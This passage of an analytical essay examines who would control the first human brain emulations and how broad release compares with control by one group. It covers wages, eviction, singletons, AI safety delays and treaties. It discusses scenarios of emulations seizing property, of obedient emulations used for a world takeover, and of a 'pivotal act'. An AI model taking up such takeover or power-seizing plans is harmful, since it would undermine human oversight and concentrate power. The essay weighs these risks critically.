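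That arrangement would be less stable if emulation gave one firm a workforce that no other firm could match. The US government could restrict Anthropic and still buy good models from its competitors. If the first firm with emulations had no competitors, officials who wanted the technology would have to deal with that firm or take it over, and Shulman's prediction would be more likely to come true.

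### What emulation groups promise

In most of these cases, the leader kept the method to itself for as long as it could, and used, sold or rented out the product. AT&T is the clearest exception. Some groups now working on brain emulation say they want to be more generous.

The Carboncopies Foundation, an American non-profit that supports emulation research, promises to work towards a future in which the availability of advances "will be universal and fair". Its *Ethics Framework*, which is still open for public comment, aims for emulation to benefit humanity broadly "rather than a privileged few". The framework does not bind anyone outside the foundation.

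The Carboncopies Foundation's newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), highlights a warning from a 2025 paper by Linssen and Koene that emulations might come in tiers, with a person's money determining how fast or how well their emulation could think. AI companies already charge more for speed, so the worry seems realistic.

The foundation probably means what it says, but it is unlikely to be the first organisation with fast emulations. It has nearly 100 team members, and it develops software for testing emulation methods and brings researchers together. It is not about to own a few million chips. Universal access would also need far more computing than exists. Today's AI chips could run about 2,500 emulations, or roughly one for every three million people.

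Eon Systems, the company with the virtual fly, is a more likely candidate. Its chief executive, Andregg, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the biggest question about superintelligence is what form it takes and "who gets to participate in it". He criticised a future in which a few laboratories build opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes for the best. He wanted uploads that could run faster than real time and keep up with AI. But he did not promise that Eon would give anyone access, or explain who would control the computers running the uploads.

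Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, apparently a draft of the company's website, sets out a business plan in which Eon would upload its first human customers in the second year for $7 million each, starting with terminally ill patients and early adopters. The price would fall to $600,000 in the fourth year and $100,000 in the sixth. Eon would also earn money by licensing AI and partnering with drug companies.

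This release would be unusual because each customer would be buying an emulation of themselves. The prices look far too low to include the cost of running it. At today's rate of $40,000 an hour for 20,000 chips, $7 million would pay for about a week, and $100,000 for two and a half hours. Customers who could not afford their own hardware would depend on whoever supplied it, and many might have to work for that supplier.

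The same draft calls a digital human "aligned by definition" and describes uploading as the only credible path to aligned superintelligence. People disagree about almost everything, so the first claim is wrong. The second matters more here, because a company that believes it has the only safe route has a reason to stop others from taking a different one. Eon's aims are therefore compatible both with selling uploads to everybody and with the takeover by well-meaning people that Shulman imagined.

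Eon's conduct so far provides a little more evidence. Eon Systems acknowledges that it built its virtual fly from components that were already public, including the brain model by Shiu, one of its own staff. When The Decoder covered the announcement, Eon had released the code for its brain model but not for the new part that connected the brain to the body. Competitors did not have that part, though a small company may have ordinary reasons for such a delay.

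Within days, Eon's engineers also corrected the company's first claim by explaining how much of the fly they had not emulated. The Carboncopies Foundation complained that viral posts like Eon's bypass the rigour that science needs. Eon overstated what it had just built, so its claims about what it will do with a human emulation decades from now deserve at least as much caution.

Eon Systems, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, but this legal form does not require them to offer access to everyone. Eon lists Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg among its advisers, but they cannot make the company follow their advice.

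Some groups barely address the question. Core Memory's podcast episode *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025) introduces Memazing, neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's start-up, which wants to build digital brains from maps of animal brains and use them to create a new kind of machine intelligence. If it succeeded, its most valuable product might be an AI design, which it could develop without emulating a human and then keep secret.

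OpenAI's history shows that early promises of openness may not last. When it began in 2015 as a non-profit, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In March 2023, when it had a commercial lead to protect, it declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety.

Eon's promises are even weaker evidence, because its present owners may have little say by the time those promises matter. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, reported that Eon had raised $3.5 million in its first funding round. Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. Even if it cost only $10 billion, that round would have covered 0.035 per cent of it. The investors or government that paid for the rest would probably decide who got access.

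## How control by one group would differ from broad release

If whoever paid for the first human emulation let everyone use the technology, many firms and countries would soon scan people and run copies of them. In the version of that world Hanson described in Extropy, total wealth grows very quickly while wages collapse, so people's fortunes depend on what they own and whether they can keep it.

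### Wages after broad release

Suppose 10,000 contract lawyers earn $200,000 a year each, and clients would still spend $2 billion a year in total if lawyers became cheaper and more numerous. One emulated lawyer agrees to copy herself whenever a copy could pay for its own computing. If computing costs $50,000 a year per copy, investors will lend money for new copies until there are 40,000 lawyers earning $50,000 each.

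| Yearly cost of running an emulation | Lawyers at work | Pay of each lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| No emulations yet | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | 20,000 | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | 40,000 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 400,000 | $5,000 |

As computing gets cheaper, a growing share of the $2 billion goes to the owners of the computers. A living lawyer who needs $15,000 a year can stay in business until the last row. Hanson expected jobs that need a body to last longer, so programmers would lose their jobs before cleaners did. The example describes a later stage, when emulations have become cheap.

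Wages worked in a similar way before the Industrial Revolution. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models pre-industrial output as *Y* = *A* · *F*(*T*, *L*), where *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labour. Technology and land hardly changed, so each extra worker added less than the one before. The population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to keep one worker alive, and land was far more valuable relative to labour than it is now. After broad release, computers would take the place of land. Factories can make more computers, unlike land, but the extra computers would mostly allow more copies to run instead of raising anyone's pay.

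AI could push human wages below subsistence before emulations could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate of a 33 per cent chance that wages fall this low within 20 years, and a 67 per cent chance within a century. By the time human emulations exist, people might already depend on something other than wages.

Hanson expected low pay to change who the workers were. Investors would look for capable people willing to work for very little, because those people's copies would be most likely to repay their loans. After many rounds of copying, most emulations would descend from a few people who value life even when it is hard, and they would take only as much leisure as made them more productive.

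### Living on capital

*The Age of Em* considers economies that double every year, month, week or day. Hanson started from an estimate that a machine shop could make a set of machines like its own in one to three months. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 in investments that kept pace would grow to about $41 million in a year. Monthly doubling seems much too fast for the first few years, because a chip factory takes about two years to build, but even much slower growth would make investors rich.

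People without investments would get nothing from this growth, and the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. Hanson advised people to swap part of their future wages for a broad mix of shares before the change came. If voters demanded help afterwards, he thought governments should tax uploads and copying to compensate the losers, rather than ban the technology. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

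Such a tax would be affordable. Giving eight billion people $15,000 a year each would cost $120 trillion, roughly the world's current annual output. After the economy had doubled four times, the same payments would take about 6 per cent of output.

The difficulty is political, because humans would need a rule that favoured them over a much larger and poorer population, and that population would have to keep accepting it. Shulman pointed out that if a government shared income equally among humans and emulations, humans would fall below subsistence. A guaranteed income for every copy would not work either, because people could claim more by making more copies.

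### Evicting whole populations

In Shulman's "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", competition threatens the emulations themselves. Suppose Alice, an emulated programmer, produces $50,000 worth of software a year and spends it all on renting her computer. Bob, an emulation of somebody else, produces 1 per cent more. Bob's backers can offer up to $50,500 for the same computer, so Alice loses it. The same happens to every other copy of Alice, so a 1 per cent advantage is enough for copies of Bob to replace the entire workforce.

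Training would have the same effect. An investor could teach a new programming language to one emulation and copy the graduate, so teaching it to every existing copy would be wasteful. Shulman imagined millions of copies of Alice in one of Google's server farms who know that a new language is coming and that Google will soon evict them. They might use politics or violence to get enough capital to stay alive, and other emulations expecting the same fate might join them. Shulman argued that this kind of power depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on who legally owns the computers.

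Hanson suggested in 1994 that many emulations would not mind being shut down. Someone who had recently made a copy might regard it as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, and competition would favour people who felt that way. But that selection would take many rounds of copying, and the first mass evictions might come sooner. Owners could make eviction less frightening by storing evicted emulations or running them very slowly, as retired emulations are run in *The Age of Em*. The emulations would still have to trust someone to keep paying for the storage.

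Shulman ended by arguing that emulations that refuse eviction will probably take the property of the humans who own the computers, but that if emulations are obedient enough to accept eviction, somebody could use equally obedient ones to take over the world.

The first half of the dilemma is stronger than the second. People can accept a harsh rule because it applies to everyone and still refuse to help one person escape all rules. Many tenants, for example, leave when a court orders them to, but few would help their landlord seize power. For an emulation, however, eviction would mean death rather than the loss of a home, so a society that relied on millions of emulations accepting it would be taking a serious risk.

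Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson advised letting emulations live, work and trade with everyone else. He gave the example of short people, who do not rise up and kill tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because they might be the next victims. He also warned against treating emulations as property. His advice is sensible, but it would be hard to follow if emulations ran much faster than humans, because the two could barely hold a conversation.

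### One group in charge

A single group that controlled nearly all computing could prevent the fall in wages by limiting the number of copies. It could also give everyone a generous income or nothing, and nobody outside the group could make it change that decision.

Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, a foreign army won or the ruler's own officials rebelled. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An emulated ruler would not age and could keep backups in several places. No foreign rival could defeat a group that dominated computing, and the group's officials might not rebel if they were loyal copies.

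Resetting emulations to saved states could also help such a regime last. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2010 talk about joint work with Shulman, the AI safety researcher Anna Salamon remarked that "Big Brother" could use resets to keep people's goals fixed.

A group that stayed in power indefinitely might come to want things that its founders would have hated. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that an emulation would tend to drift away from the person it came from unless someone took steps to prevent it. A ruler running at five times human speed would live through five centuries in every calendar century, which would leave more time for drift. Resetting the group's leaders would prevent this only by erasing what they had learned.

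A group that controlled Earth would probably gain control of far more resources beyond it. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, and the galaxy has at least 100 billion other stars. Energy use would reach the Sun's whole output after 44 doublings, which would take less than four years at one doubling a month. Building the machinery to collect that energy would surely take longer, but even at one doubling a year it would take only 44 years. The people in charge at that point could decide what happens to nearly all the resources anyone will ever use.

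| | After broad release | Under one group |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Many governments, firms and buyers | The group's leaders |
| Who owns things | Mostly people who already have capital | Whoever the group allows |
| When war is likely | At any time while rivals remain | During the takeover, or if the group splits |
| Who can correct mistakes | Rivals can avoid a failed policy, but nobody can recall the software | Only the group |
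| Use of space | Rivals may race to claim it | The group can ration it |

Whether control by one group or broad release carries more risk of war depends on the period considered. If rival powers had a 0.5 per cent chance of a devastating war each year, the chance of at least one in five centuries would be 92 per cent. A group that disarmed everyone could prevent that, so someone who cares mainly about the distant future might reasonably accept a large risk of war at the start. But the takeover would put people alive today in danger, and the benefit would depend on the group governing well and holding together.

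Rivals are most useful when nobody knows which policy is best. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage but later got the money from Spain, an option he would not have had under a single ruler.

If rival groups raced to claim star systems, they would waste resources, because a slightly faster ship could win a whole system. Well below the speed of light, making a ship 10 per cent faster takes 21 per cent more energy. If every rival does this, they arrive in the same order with less fuel left. Near the speed of light, each further gain in speed takes far more energy. A single group would have no reason to race, but neither would several groups that agreed beforehand who owned what and could enforce the agreement.

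### What competition could destroy

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questions whether unchecked competition would leave anything of value. In one scenario, emulations outsource parts of their thinking to specialised modules, starting with tasks such as arithmetic and language and eventually including their decisions. More efficient competitors replace the emulations that keep doing their own thinking. The economy could end up full of intelligent machinery but without any conscious beings.

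In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work. Humour, friendship, art and play helped our ancestors to survive, and people still enjoy them, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will stay useful. He does not predict either outcome and allows that a roughly human-like mind might prove the most efficient, but he argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence.

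People who keep time for play could end up with a shrinking share of the world's wealth even if nobody takes anything from them. Suppose they start with half of it and people who only work have the other half. If the players' wealth grows by 9 per cent a month and the workers' by 10 per cent, the players will own a quarter of the total after ten years and 0.4 per cent after fifty.

In those first ten years, the group's own wealth has grown about 31,000-fold, so it is hard to call the result a disaster for its members. Bostrom argues that the resources others claim are no longer available for better uses. This matters most once growth slows, as it eventually must. Ships spreading from Earth at a constant speed reach new stars at a rate that rises only with the square of time, while a population of copies can keep doubling.

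Bostrom gives three reasons why buying and selling might not protect the things people value. Powerful competitors might steal, openly or by influencing the law. The people who care about play and friendship might stop caring over time, or their descendants might not care. And if a million people want that way of life to survive, each may leave the others to pay for it.

Bostrom would prefer to tax the dangerous forms of efficiency and subsidise lives worth living. But a country that did this alone would fall behind others, so he concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy going.

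Bostrom's argument supports eventual coordination, but it gives no reason to think that the first firm or army to get emulations should provide it. He would also count a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. He also warns that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide tyranny. If competition works as slowly as in the example above, people would have years to negotiate, though a bigger difference in growth would leave them less time.

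Like Bostrom, Hanson thinks emulations will give up most "frills". The two differ mainly in how they judge that result, and evidence about the economy cannot settle the disagreement. If copies of people who love hard work are glad to be alive, Hanson thinks their lives are worth having, even if there are many of them and each is poor.

### Hanson's case against central control

Hanson argued that preventing low wages would require controlling people everywhere. A law could require anyone who created an emulation to give it enough money for a life of leisure, but cheap workers would be so valuable that, without "global and draconian enforcement", people would run them illegally. In Extropy he made a similar point about banning uploads. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop them anyway, and even a world government might not catch people who copied in secret.

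Unlicensed copying gets harder to stop as emulations need fewer chips and become easier to hide. A group that wanted to stop it could need so much surveillance that it would also be able to stop any opposition.

Commenters on LessWrong raised the opposite worry about a world with no central control. In *A world of competing human emulations*, one feared that people would fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they liked to them without anyone finding out. The commenter argued that governments protect citizens partly because citizens can rise up, which people locked inside a server could not do. This is a serious objection to broad release, but it also applies to control by one group, which would have every emulation on its own servers and answer to no outside authority.

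### Holding back to make AI safe

A first holder could refuse to release emulations without wanting to rule anyone. In the 2010 talk, Salamon suggested using them to work out how to build AI safely. Competitors racing to build AI are tempted to skip precautions. Unlike AI, emulations would be more or less human, with familiar values, so researchers could prepare safeguards for them in advance.

If one group controlled the emulations, their speed would turn its lead over rivals into a much longer period of research. Salamon put the American lead in developing nuclear weapons at four years. A lead of that length would give emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures.

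At five times human speed, an emulation would experience four years as 20, and a four-month lead as 20 months. That would still be valuable, especially with many researchers, but it is far less than 4,000 years.

Salamon also mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. As computers improve, less clever people can do more with them. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the computers would not seem to them to get any faster. They would have more time to understand each AI program before a more powerful one became possible.

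Giving the researchers extra time would not slow down anyone outside. When the lead ran out, the holder would need either a safe design that its rivals wanted to use or a way to stop them from using their own. A holder that began by waiting could therefore end up trying to take control. Salamon said that emulation was not a stable state and expected it to lead to extinction, totalitarianism or an explosion in AI abilities that people might or might not control.

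Waiting keeps the choice open, because nobody can undo a release. This is a good argument for a short delay, but it gets weaker the longer the delay lasts, because the holder may come to enjoy its position and computers will keep improving. Hanson warned in 1994 that if uploading arrived when computers were very cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. Eckersley and Sandberg likewise concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, since slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

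Emulation might also add to the danger. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, points out that people would probably still build more capable AI afterwards, so they would have to survive two dangerous changes. Suppose emulation carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and AI without emulation carries 20 per cent. Getting emulation first then lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent.

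Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before powerful AI. Faster computers, better brain scans and better models of neurons would all help AI developers too. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg thought the research need not help AI much, because a team can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. Which comes first matters less now than in 2010, because a group with emulations would more likely be trying to manage powerful AI than to get ahead of it.

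### Why the first people uploaded would share power

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* ends by stating a preference for a world of competing human emulations over a "benevolent machine god". It predicts that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, and that an emulation that became a singleton would carefully guard that person and improve their life. This seems plausible, but it gives little reassurance about how the other eight billion people would fare.

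A commenter asked why the first people uploaded would go on to upload everybody else once they had power. The author replied that nothing could guarantee it, but that in their place the author would probably upload many other "rationalists" next and would not become a singleton. This is worrying because the outcome would depend on the character of whoever goes first, and even a generous person would next upload people much like themselves.

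One proposal is to start by uploading more than ten people, so that if some turned out to be cruel, the others could band together against them. This is better than uploading one person. But ten or so people in control of the world's computers would still be a very small ruling group, and they might find it easier to agree with one another than to give up power.

The author also suggested choosing the first few groups for philosophical ability, to avoid making somebody's mistake permanent. The commenter replied that such people would not be representative. They would be more likely to be atheists, for example, so religious people would have reason to object. The commenter preferred pausing AI development for several decades and found uploading selected people "a lot scarier", partly because power corrupts.

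Another commenter doubted that emulations would stay human, because a company that redesigned its minds to hold a million things in working memory would probably beat one that used only faithful copies of people. The author thought regulators could ban reckless changes, or that a small team of early emulations might perform a "pivotal act", an intervention that removes the danger for good. But an intervention that powerful would be very close to the control by one group that the author wanted to avoid.

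### Treaties, alliances and shared projects

Several arrangements fall between publishing everything and letting one group rule, including the treaties with inspections that Shulman preferred. Inspection would be easiest while emulations still needed thousands of chips, so governments would have to agree to a treaty before most voters had seen any effect on their own lives.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets some precedent for agreeing early. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it two years before anyone landed on the Moon, and it bars countries from claiming territory in space. It did not settle how to share the resources there, so it would do little to prevent a race once those resources became valuable.

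Countries could also build the first emulations in a joint project, so that none of them had a monopoly. If three members had equal numbers of chips and identical software, one that broke away would face twice as many emulations as it could run. But the United States has most of the world's AI chips, so it could leave with the software and immediately run more emulations than everyone else combined. China would have little reason to join unless the agreement also limited or shared the hardware.

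Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to make promises they could not break. Members of an alliance could scan each other's minds to check that they meant to keep an agreement, and perhaps alter their own motives so they could not change sides. Researchers do not know how to do this for a human brain. If they learned how, rival governments could trust a shared project much more, but a single ruler could use the same technique to make every emulation loyal.

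Bostrom also describes a simpler safeguard against gradual changes of mind. Before altering itself, an emulation could appoint an unaltered copy to watch the results and reverse them within a fixed time. A ruling council could give a panel of earlier copies a similar veto over new powers. This would work only if someone other than the council controlled the computers running the panel.
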